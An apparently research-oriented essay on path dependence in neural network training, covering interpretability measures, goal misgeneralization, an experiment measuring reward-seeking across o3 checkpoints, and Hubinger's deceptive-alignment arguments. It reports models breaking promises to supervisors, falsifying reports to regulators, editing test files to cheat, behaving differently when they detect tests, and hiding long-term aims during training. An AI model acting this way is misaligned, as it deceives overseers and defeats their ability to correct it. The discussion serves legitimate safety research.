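A unit scores 0.5 if it uses the sine and cosine of one frequency equally. The average score was 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steadily trained ones.

The styles differed in how efficiently the networks encoded these features. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted each network's smallest weights and recorded how fast its accuracy fell. On modular addition, steadily trained networks with small initial weights could lose far more weights than grokked ones. In the most extreme case, which also used a stronger weight penalty, deleting 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5%. But that network's specialization score was almost ten times lower, a sign that its wave representation was breaking down, so the result doesn't show that the network stored the same features more efficiently.

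The advantage of steady training also disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and it was absent in the Ising task. The initial weight scale therefore had no visible effect on the kind of feature these networks learned, but it had a lasting effect on encoding efficiency in one task under some settings.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

Taking a network apart by hand is slow, so researchers often compare networks by measures that require no explanation of either. One is representational similarity. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activity of a layer in each network on the same inputs, with one row per input and every column shifted to average zero. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

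$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two layers represent the inputs identically up to rotation and overall scale, so reordering the units has no effect.

Two networks can have a high CKA and still differ in important ways. Suppose each layer contains two unrelated features, one with variance 100 that both networks share, and one with variance 1 that differs completely between them. The CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, even if the small feature determines what a network does on rare inputs. CKA also doesn't measure how later layers use the features, so the two Ising networks, which compute exactly the same energy and magnetization, would score 1.

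*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds on representational similarity to test whether two models implement the same algorithm when the algorithm is unknown. It proves that similarity is necessary and sufficient for equivalence as the paper defines it. Applying the idea requires a similarity measure that detects small but important features.

The loss barrier is a measure of whether two networks lie in the same valley of the loss. For networks with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, it is the greatest rise in loss along the straight line between them:

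$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[\,L\big(\lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\theta'\big) - \lambda L(\theta) - (1-\lambda)L(\theta')\Big]$$

In the one-weight model, the solutions at 1 and −1 both have zero loss, but the loss halfway between them is 1, so the barrier is 1. These two solutions compute different functions. However, a barrier can also separate networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units.

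Kwok and colleagues checked for this in their branching experiments with image classifiers. When they disturbed one of two copies near the start of training, the trained copies had a large barrier between them, and reordering the units to match didn't reduce it. Copies with larger barriers between them also tended to have less similar representations. These results suggest that a tiny early change produced real differences in function, although a better way of matching units might still lower the barrier.

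Two networks can also have different mechanisms when there is no barrier between them. In the Ising example, every mixture of the two networks scores 1 on aligned grids and about 0 on random ones, so there is no barrier, yet the networks disagree on the half-and-half grid. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* treats a straight line without a barrier as a sign of similar mechanisms, citing experiments on fully trained vision models in which networks connected this way were insensitive to the same changes in the data. This link may often hold in practice, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

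### Causal tests and their noise

A causal test changes the activity of one component and records the effect on the output. Suppose a language model has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one in the prompt $x$. The experimenter replaces a component's activity $M(x)$ with its activity on a prompt $x'$ that contains a different year. If $Y$ measures how strongly the model prefers a correct answer, the component's effect is

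$$S = Y\big(x, M(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M(x)\big)$$

Averaging over many prompts and keeping only the connections with the largest effects gives a circuit.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested how reproducible such circuits are within a single model. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. With a popular faster approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

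They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. When they drew new random samples from the same set of prompts, the average index was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that level of overlap, two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. The choice of method changed the circuits even more. On the year task in a small Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 10 connections and another gave 28, with only 3 in common. Both circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 20% and 19%.

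An overlap of 0.56 between the circuits of two different networks would therefore not be evidence that the networks differ. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

Some of this variation is real. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) introduce a method that substantially reduces the variation from resampling, but they also find that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits in the same model. A comparison between two networks should therefore use the same prompts for both.

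### Feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to break down a model's internal activity into recognizable features. It approximates each activity vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $z_i$ is how strongly it is active, and most of the $z_i$ are zero.

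Dictionaries don't reliably find a model's true features, so two models can't be compared just by comparing their lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the dictionary's initial weights. They paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B.

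Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. For example, one dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The most similar feature in the other dictionary (similarity 0.10) responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Even across nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

The disagreement looks less serious in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, where Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable features, those that almost never reappeared, had little individual effect, and removing four times as many of them did less damage than removing the stable ones. Together, the unstable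 features covered much the same region of the model's activity in every dictionary.

Different directions can cover the same region, as three dimensions are enough to show. One dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another

$$\tfrac13(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac13(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac13(2, -1, 2)$$

The highest cosine similarity between any two directions from different dictionaries is 0.67, so no features count as shared under the test. But both sets of directions span the whole space, so an experimenter who compared the subspaces they span would find a perfect match.

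### Separating noise from real differences

To tell whether two networks differ by more than the instrument does, an experimenter needs several independent readings of each. For a dictionary, that means training it again with another seed. For a circuit, it means drawing another sample of prompts. Let $D(A,B)$ be the average distance between a reading of network $A$ and a reading of network $B$, and let $D(A,A)$ be the average distance between two readings of $A$. The difference beyond instrument noise is then

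$$D(A,B) - \tfrac12\big[D(A,A) + D(B,B)\big]$$

Suppose that circuits from the same network have an average distance of 0.44 (one minus an overlap of 0.56), and circuits from different networks have an average distance of 0.50. The difference beyond noise is only 0.06, so the distance of 0.50 doesn't mean that the networks share only half their circuit. Estimating the effect of training seeds would require many pairs of networks, since one pair might be unusual.

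Controls can show whether a method for comparing mechanisms works. The method should find no difference between a network and a copy with its units reordered, but it should find a circuit-level difference between networks that perform modular addition with the Clock and Pizza algorithms. The reordered copy would expose the mistake of directly comparing dictionary directions from two networks, which is meaningless because each direction is defined in terms of its own network's units. The experimenter could instead check whether features from the two networks are active on the same pieces of text.

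More readings cannot help if several explanations fit one network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, so there was no sampling noise. They found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid interpretations in terms of logical operations such as "and" and "or". When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, both fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different ways.

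The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because fewer units were left unused, but didn't solve the problem. These networks are tiny, and nobody has checked every explanation of a large one.

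Two research teams could therefore study the same network, attribute different algorithms to it, and both be right by the usual standards. If they studied two networks trained from different seeds, they might mistake the difference between their explanations for path dependence. To avoid that, they could test every candidate explanation on both networks, or look for an intervention for which the explanations predict different results. For modular addition, they could remove all but one circle, because the clock and pizza formulas then predict different errors.

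## Differences in the learned objective

A model's learned objective is what its behaviour is directed at. It is the hardest outcome to compare between runs, because several objectives can produce identical behaviour throughout training.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level toward a coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for collecting the coin, but the agent learned to run to the right. The paper explains that the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go right" called for the same actions. Any reward for one was also a reward for the other, so more training on such levels could not have corrected the agent.

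A level with the coin on the left distinguishes these two aims, but not "go right" from "go to the far wall". This kind of test can only distinguish among aims the experimenter thought of.

### Three definitions of an objective

The behavioural definition is based on what a model does when possible aims conflict. The model's score for an aim is the share of such conflicts in which it acts on that aim.

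Under the represented-goal definition, a model's objective is an outcome that it represents internally, where the representation causes the model to act to bring that outcome about. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a broader notion, the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. A reflex to grab trash whenever it comes into view is also a cognitive pattern, so finding a computation that influences actions is not enough to show that a model has a represented goal. In CoinRun, an experimenter could edit the part of the agent's internal activity that seems to represent the coin's position. If the agent then ran to the edited position, that would be good evidence of a represented goal.

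The attributed-goal definition makes no claim about the inside of the model. The objective is whichever aim best predicts the model's actions:

$$\hat g = \arg\max_{g}\Big[\sum_i \log P(a_i \mid x_i, g) - C(g)\Big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the action the model took in situation $x_i$, and $P$ is the probability that a competent agent with aim $g$ would have taken it. The penalty $C(g)$ is larger for more complicated aims. Without it, the aim "do exactly what this model does" would always fit best.

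The definitions give different results for an agent with no stable aim. Suppose an agent runs to the coin in levels with a blue background and runs right in levels with a green one. If half the test levels are blue, its behavioural score is 50% for each aim, the same as for an agent that chooses at random. The attributed-goal method still selects one of the aims, although neither predicts more than about half the choices. A rule based on the background colour predicts all of them without referring to an aim, so the method should attribute an aim only if it predicts the choices better than the best description without one. Under the represented-goal definition, the agent has no such goal, but failing to find one is weak evidence of this because the tools for finding features and circuits are still unreliable.

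Suppose an agent runs to the coin when it detects a test and runs right otherwise. If it detects 90% of the tests, its behavioural score for the coin is 90%, but that score poorly predicts what it does outside tests. The attributed-goal method is misleading in the same way if all its data come from tests the agent detected. An experimenter who could find and switch off the computation that detects tests would expose the other behaviour, but would first have to suspect that the agent detects tests.

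The behavioural definition is the easiest to apply consistently across many runs. The best current method builds on it by changing a model's beliefs about its situation and recording how its behaviour changes.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

In reinforcement learning for language models, a grader is an automated process that scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims to do what the developer intends behaves the same as one that aims for a high score, just as the two aims in CoinRun led to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A belief here is information the model recalls and acts on.

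They give two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy trains on invented articles, memos and transcripts from a world in which the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer explicit loops. The other trains on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy gets about 9,200 documents, half of them about each party. The documents cover only what the parties prefer and never how AI models respond, so a copy can't just imitate a described response. Both copies then write code, and the researchers count how often each uses a comprehension. The measure is

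$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the rate of the feature $f$, here comprehensions. In the first term the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative, and in the second term they have changed places. A model that always follows the grader scores 1, and one that always follows the other party scores −1. A model that uses comprehensions 70% of the time whatever it believes scores 0. So does a model that failed to absorb the documents, which makes a zero hard to interpret.

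The documents have to describe two parties with opposing preferences. In early trials they described only one, and models inferred other parties' preferences from that description. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European Union law favors comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and began to write comprehensions.

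Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but models may recognize the test. One model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. These are real examples of the agent that behaves differently when it detects a test. Training on documents is meant to avoid this problem, but Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable model might notice the implanted beliefs too.

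To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

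### A broken promise, early and late

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law) grew during the run. The gaps between those three parties changed little. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and in a promise-keeping task, but mixed on two of the other evaluations.

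An existing gap might have widened because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, without any change in the model's learned objective. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In the promise-keeping task, a model needs a restricted tool to finish some code, but to get the necessary permissions, it has to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of trials in which each copy made the promise and then broke it.

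| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 68 |

In one trial, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader probably runs unit tests, made the promise and broke it. In a second task, the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to a regulator. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

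The gap is more informative than either percentage alone. At the early checkpoint, extra training on either set of documents made promise-breaking much less frequent, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. At the late checkpoint, the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task left the rate about the same, as expected if the model already acted as though graders reward completion.

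Each percentage comes from about 300 trials of a single trained copy, so the documents that copy received could affect the result. Højmark and colleagues tested this by repeating one coding-style setting five times on a smaller model. The rate of comprehensions ranged from 82% to 86%. Each copy gave 200 to 245 usable answers, and sampling error alone would produce a range of about 6 points across five identical copies, so the repeats show no sign of further noise. However, any two of the five document sets shared more than 80% of their documents, and the researchers treat the spread as a lower bound. The noise would have to be many times larger to explain the difference between a 16-point gap and a 78-point gap.

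A high score doesn't show why a model follows the grader. One model might seek reward as an end, and another as a means, for instance to avoid modification. Both follow the grader's preferences as long as there is a grader to satisfy, and Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect models that seek reward as an end. Seeking it as a means requires extra reasoning about when to stop, which training never uses and which might therefore gradually disappear. An experimenter could test for the difference by teaching further copies of the model that scores no longer affect it. A model that seeks reward only to avoid modification would then have no reason to follow the grader.

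### One run is not a comparison of runs

All four checkpoints come from one run. They show that reward-seeking changed during the run and that the early checkpoint was a poor guide to the late one, but they give no evidence about whether different runs would be consistent. If OpenAI repeated the run with a new seed, the late checkpoint might again have a gap of 78 points, or it might have hardly any gap.

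Two other models in the same paper had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader's choice of comprehensions or loops was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points before the training and 15 after. Only one model in each pair had the additional reinforcement learning, so the comparison is evidence that rewarding cheating increases reward-seeking. This is an effect of what the models were trained on, not of the path they took.

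In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not replicate the effect. This difference from the o3 result doesn't show path dependence either, because o3 and Olmo 3 differ in size, data, graders and almost everything else. It may not even reflect a difference in objectives. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model may reflect only a poor set-up.

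### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

Without repeated runs, theory can at least suggest which objectives should recur. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat the answers a model might give as a population. A trait is any measurable property of those answers, such as agreement with the user. Let $s$ be an answer's score for the trait, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ is 1, because the probabilities still sum to 1. If each answer keeps its score, the average trait level $T$ changes by

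$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

In this invented example, a training step makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. So a trait that correlates with rewarded answers becomes more common, even if the reward ignores it. This effect is the selection term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

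| Answer | Probability before | $\omega$ | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the user | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Correct, disagrees | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, agrees with the user | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Wrong, disagrees | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.44, and the covariance is 0.04. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They compare it to a Soviet experiment that bred foxes only for tameness but also produced floppy ears and spotted coats.

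For traits inside the model, such as the activity of a feature, the full equation has a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$. This term accounts for any change in the same answer's score after the weights change.

In one test, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. The result resembles CoinRun because following the suggestion and finding the answer coincide more often as the suggestions improve.

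Another test tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model as it trained on word problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five of 20 steps. The estimated and measured changes at each step had a correlation of 0.98. A high correlation is expected because the equation is true by definition and uses the model's probabilities from after the step, but the test shows that a limited sample of answers is enough to estimate the terms. Soubki and colleagues say that their equation accounts for changes but does not forecast a training run.

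Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar purpose. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. These measurements give researchers a shared way to compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which are still mostly qualitative.

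### Which objectives should recur

Forecasting how common a trait will become requires an extra assumption about how the covariance behaves over time. If a trait is common at the start and keeps a positive covariance with the updates, every run should end up with more of it. A trait unrelated to reward has a covariance of zero on average but not in every batch, so its frequency can drift up in one run and down in another. Whether training reinforces a rare trait depends on chance, because training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives. If one answer in 10,000 has the trait, a run that samples 5,000 answers has a 61% chance of never producing it.

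Objectives that coincide in training are a special case, because they earn the same reward. In the basic form of reinforcement learning described earlier, the average push toward a strategy is proportional to how often the model already uses it. Suppose a model initially aims at the developer's intention in 6% of its answers and at the grader's approval in 3%, succeeds equally often with each aim, and fails in the remaining answers. The first aim gets twice the push, so its lead grows. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this pattern as "rich-get-richer". If one aim has a clear lead at the start, most runs from the same model should end with the same aim. Runs could end differently if the two aims are nearly tied, because the first few hundred answers could decide the result. A change to the model before reinforcement learning could reverse the lead,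 and therefore the outcome of every run.

Variety in the training tasks also matters. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking likelier to emerge, even from a very low starting probability. A short calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of task, each with its own trick that earns a high reward, and that reward-seeking works on all of them. Each step uses one kind of task. Any step can then reinforce reward-seeking, but only one step in $N$ can reinforce a given trick. If reward-seeking starts with probability $p$ everywhere and each trick starts with probability $q$ on its own task, reward-seeking gains on the tricks when

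$$p > \frac{q}{N}$$

If $q$ is 1% and $p$ is 0.01%, the break-even point is 100 kinds of task. The boundary is a straight line when $p$ and $N$ are plotted on logarithmic axes, and *Physics of RL* also reports a nearly straight one.

The calculation assumes that reinforcing reward-seeking on one task strengthens it equally on all the others, which may not hold for real models. If it roughly does, runs with very varied tasks should consistently learn reward-seeking, and runs with few tasks should consistently learn the tricks. Seeds should differ most near the boundary between the two. A single run like o3's cannot test this, because its rising gap could reflect either a trait that every run would acquire or one that this run acquired by chance.

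### A run-to-run test of objectives

Repeating reinforcement learning from the same starting model, say ten times, would settle the matter. The tasks, their order, the grader and the number of steps would stay the same, and only the random numbers used to sample the model's answers would vary. The answers may then diverge between runs, because each model generates its own training data. A separate set of runs could vary the order of the tasks, and another could vary the pretraining seed.

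Each finished model then needs several independent scores for reward-seeking. For every score, the experimenter generates new documents and trains two new copies. Let $\bar g_i$ be the average gap for run $i$ over $m$ such repeats, and let $\sigma_e^2$ be the variance between repeats on the same model. The variance that really belongs to the runs is then approximately

$$\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\bar g_i) - \frac{\sigma_e^2}{m}$$

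Suppose $m$ is 3. If the run averages have a standard deviation of 20 points and repeats on one model have a standard deviation of 6, the estimated standard deviation between runs is about 19.7 points, and almost none of the spread is noise. If the two standard deviations are instead 5 and 8 points, the estimate falls to about 2 points, which ten runs could not distinguish from zero.

Ten runs with three repeats need 60 trained copies for one pair of parties and one feature. Also scoring a checkpoint from the middle of each run, to measure within-run persistence, brings the total to 120. Højmark and colleagues trained 144 copies for the coding-style comparison alone, so 120 is feasible. The ten reinforcement-learning runs would take most of the compute, and a team could do them first with a small open model.

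The experimenter would also need controls. A model deliberately trained to please the grader should score high, and the experimenter should question every copy directly to confirm that it learned its documents. Otherwise, a run whose final model retained little of its documents would look like a run that produced a different objective. Even with these controls, if an objective arises in 10% of runs, an experiment with ten runs has about a 35% chance of missing it.

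Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment has part of this design. They repeated each condition with three seeds and tested the models on problems where the suggestion conflicts with the right answer. But three runs that agree can't rule out that as many as 63% of runs would behave differently, and the experiment measured only one habit in a very small model.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) comes closer in the number of runs. Zhong trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times, for 600 steps each, on prompts that were mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. All runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Zhong tested two ways of asking for the reward, with 30 seeds for each. The trained models included one that claimed humanlike feelings, a party loyalist, and one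 that praised its own answers as a perfect exam script. The original model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba, while the trained models' identities ranged from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China".

This is strong evidence that the seed alone can change how a model describes itself after reinforcement learning. Zhong calls it a toy project, and many of the models had started to answer "yes" to almost any question, which inflates how often they claim to be conscious. The self-chosen reward also makes divergence more likely than in ordinary training, because a model that came to rate one style highly would keep reinforcing it, whereas an outside grader applies the same standard in every run. Nor does a persona show that the model has learned a matching objective. The party loyalist might act on its loyalty when that conflicts with a user's request, or it might only talk that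 way. Telling these apart would take a test in which loyalty to the party and helping the user call for different actions.

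## What arguments about deceptive alignment require

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that training will probably produce deceptive models whether path dependence is high or low. His argument for each case rests on several premises about learned objectives, and only some of those premises are claims of path dependence.

### Three models that behave alike

Both arguments assume that training is so hard and varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. In CoinRun, for example, the developers would keep moving the coin until going right stopped working.

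Hubinger describes three kinds of model that would pass such training, using a comparison he credits to Buck Shlegeris. In it, God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants the same things as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to require. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but follows it to stay out of hell. Hubinger calls the corresponding models internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned.

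All three behave perfectly in training, so their loss and their answers to familiar inputs do not distinguish them. The outcome that matters is the learned objective, classified coarsely enough that deceptive models count as the same result whether they aim at paperclips or stamps.

### The high version: an aim frozen too early

Early in training, the model picks up a rough aim that mostly works, such as moving to the right. Training then improves both the aim and the model's understanding of the world. Both improvements have diminishing returns, so Hubinger doubts that training would perfect the aim first. He expects the model to learn that it is being trained and what training rewards, while its aim is still imperfect.

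The model then knows more about what its developers want than its aim reflects. Gradient descent could fix this by replacing the aim with a pointer to that knowledge. But a pointer can be slightly wrong, as when a duckling follows the first thing it sees instead of its mother. Correcting the pointer takes many steps, each with a smaller gain than the last. Alternatively, gradient descent could extend the existing aim into the distant future. A model that aims at gold coins forever has a reason to satisfy its developers now and collect coins later. This single short change gives the best performance that the model's knowledge allows, so Hubinger expects training to make it.

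From then on the aim has no effect on training performance, so the loss produces no gradient that would correct it. Hubinger makes an exception for regularization, which can change weights even when performance is perfect.

The argument depends on the aim being complicated. Predicting text is a simple aim, and Hubinger guessed that pretraining alone would not make language models deceptive. He was more worried about later training toward something like human approval.

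Hubinger's evidence about the order is thin. He noted that developers spend far more computation on pretraining, which mostly teaches a model about the world, than on fine-tuning, which mostly adjusts its aim. A listener replied that this suggested the aim takes little computation to learn. Hubinger agreed that it was unclear what the comparison implied about timing.

An invented example shows what kind of path dependence this version needs. Suppose the error in a model's aim starts at 100%, shrinks by 0.1% of its current size at each step, and is harmless below 1%. The aim then becomes good enough after about 4,600 steps. If the model understands its training at step 3,000, the error is still about 5%, and the model keeps it. Suppose also that the step at which the model understands its training varies between seeds, with a standard deviation of 300 steps. Only about one run in 20 million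 would get the aim right in time, so practically every run ends up deceptive. But if a change delayed understanding to around step 5,000, most runs would get the aim right first and would not become deceptive.

So the high-path-dependence version of the argument requires the final objective to depend on whether the aim or the understanding arises first. That can be true even if the order is the same in every ordinary run, so runs with different seeds don't have to end differently.

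### Do the assumptions produce path dependence?

A reader of the talk doubted that they do. As this reader understood it, the argument assumes that each step reduces the loss over all the training data, and that training never moves between states with equal loss. But if every step uses all the data, the order of the examples can't affect the model's behaviour, though different data still could.

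The reader is right about data order, but the initial weights can still matter. The one-weight model satisfies both assumptions, since each step follows the average loss and a run that reaches zero loss stays there. But the sign of its starting weight determines which function it learns. The assumptions therefore allow path dependence only when there are several separate solutions and ordinary starting weights lead to different ones.

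Another reader asked why Hubinger's reasoning about stages should stop applying if all runs converge, since a correct description of how training proceeds should apply to every run. Someone replied that when paths converge, finding a deceptive model halfway through training is little evidence about the finished model, because training could still reach an aligned solution.

Both readers are partly right, because runs that converge may have high or low within-run persistence. We can predict the result from the stages of training only if a run that becomes deceptive stays deceptive.

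The two versions of Hubinger's argument also make opposite assumptions about what happens once a model performs perfectly. The high version assumes that an aim stays as it is once it no longer affects the loss, while the low version assumes that training keeps moving among equally good solutions until it reaches the simplest. The two-weight network can behave either way, depending on whether training penalizes large weights.

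On this point, Hubinger later cited an experiment in which he and his colleagues had trained models to reason deceptively. Further safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. A critic objected that the researchers had trained the deception in directly, and that deception arising from a model's own aims might respond differently to the same safety training.

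### The low version: the simplest model that fits

In the low-path-dependence version of the argument, the stages of training don't matter, because every ordinary run ends with the simplest solution that fits the training data. "Simplest" here means that the solution's algorithm takes the fewest bits to specify in the weights.

Hubinger treats a model as a description of the world, a planning procedure and an aim. Every model that performs well needs much the same world description and planning procedure, so the comparison depends on the aim. An internally aligned model has to store everything its developers want, and a corrigibly aligned model has to store a pointer that always picks out the right thing. A deceptive model can store any long-term aim, including one with a very short description, such as "gold coins".

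A listener objected that a deceptive model must be more complex because it also has to represent and reason about the training process. Hubinger answered that every model in the comparison understands the training process. He said the deceptive model works out what to do while it is running, so deception takes more computing time but doesn't require a longer description.

That extra reasoning counts against deception if training favours fast algorithms. Hubinger thinks such a preference would be too weak to help, because developers want models that generalize well. He showed results from translation models in which the smallest one that could fit the training data had the worst test loss. Size is only a rough substitute for the number of reasoning steps, though, so this is indirect evidence about deception.

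| Version | Premise | Input | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The model understands its training before its aim is right | None; this describes a typical run | Aim and understanding at each checkpoint |
| High | That order decides whether the aim is corrected | Order in which the aim and understanding arise | Final learned objective |
| High | Later training leaves the aim alone | Aim at the time deception begins | Final learned objective |
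| Low | All ordinary runs reach the same kind of objective | Initial weights, data order, small details of the set-up | Final learned objective |
| Low | Training selects the simplest solution | None; this compares possible solutions | Which solution training reaches |
| Low | The simplest solution is deceptive | None; this compares possible solutions | Length of each description |

Only one of the three premises in the low-path-dependence version, the one about all ordinary runs, is a claim about path dependence, and it favours neither deception nor honesty. If every run converges and the simplest solution is honest, every run produces an honest model. Even with perfect evidence of convergence, the case for deception would depend entirely on the claims about simplicity.

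### BERT and failed reinforcement learning

Hubinger's main evidence for high path dependence was McCoy and colleagues' set of 100 fine-tuned BERT models, which performed alike on familiar sentences but very differently on some unfamiliar ones. That study varied the seed and measured off-distribution predictions, whereas the high-path-dependence version of the argument is about how the order in which a model learns things affects the objective it learns.

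The BERT scores also come from finished models, so they can't show which rule each model learned first. A closer test would record when the word-overlap shortcut and the correct grammar appear in each run, change which comes first, and check whether the final rule changes too. The result would still be about grammar, but the test would at least vary the right kind of input, the order of learning.

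He also showed reinforcement-learning results in which one set-up, run several times, sometimes learned the task and sometimes learned almost nothing. These runs differ in training performance, but the high version assumes that every model under comparison performs perfectly in training, so a failed run falls outside the argument. A paper he cited describes how researchers can reach statistical significance by repeating a training run and reporting the best result. This is also evidence about performance. It shows that scores vary between runs, but two runs with different scores might still produce models with the same aim.

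### Grokking

As evidence of low path dependence, Hubinger pointed to grokking in networks trained on arithmetic. He concluded that what happened during the long period before they generalized did not matter, because the networks were bound to reach the exact algorithm eventually.

These experiments measure accuracy on new arithmetic problems. Each problem has only one right answer, so two networks that get every problem right give the same answers. In deceptive alignment, however, several different aims fit everything that training tests. Training runs could reliably produce the same arithmetic answers and still differ in which of those aims the network learns.

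The later work on modular addition suggests convergence at an abstract level. If McCracken and colleagues are right, clocks and pizzas carry out the same algorithm. Manning-Coe and colleagues also found the same kind of internal feature in networks that had grokked and networks that had not. But in modular addition, the data determine the correct answer.

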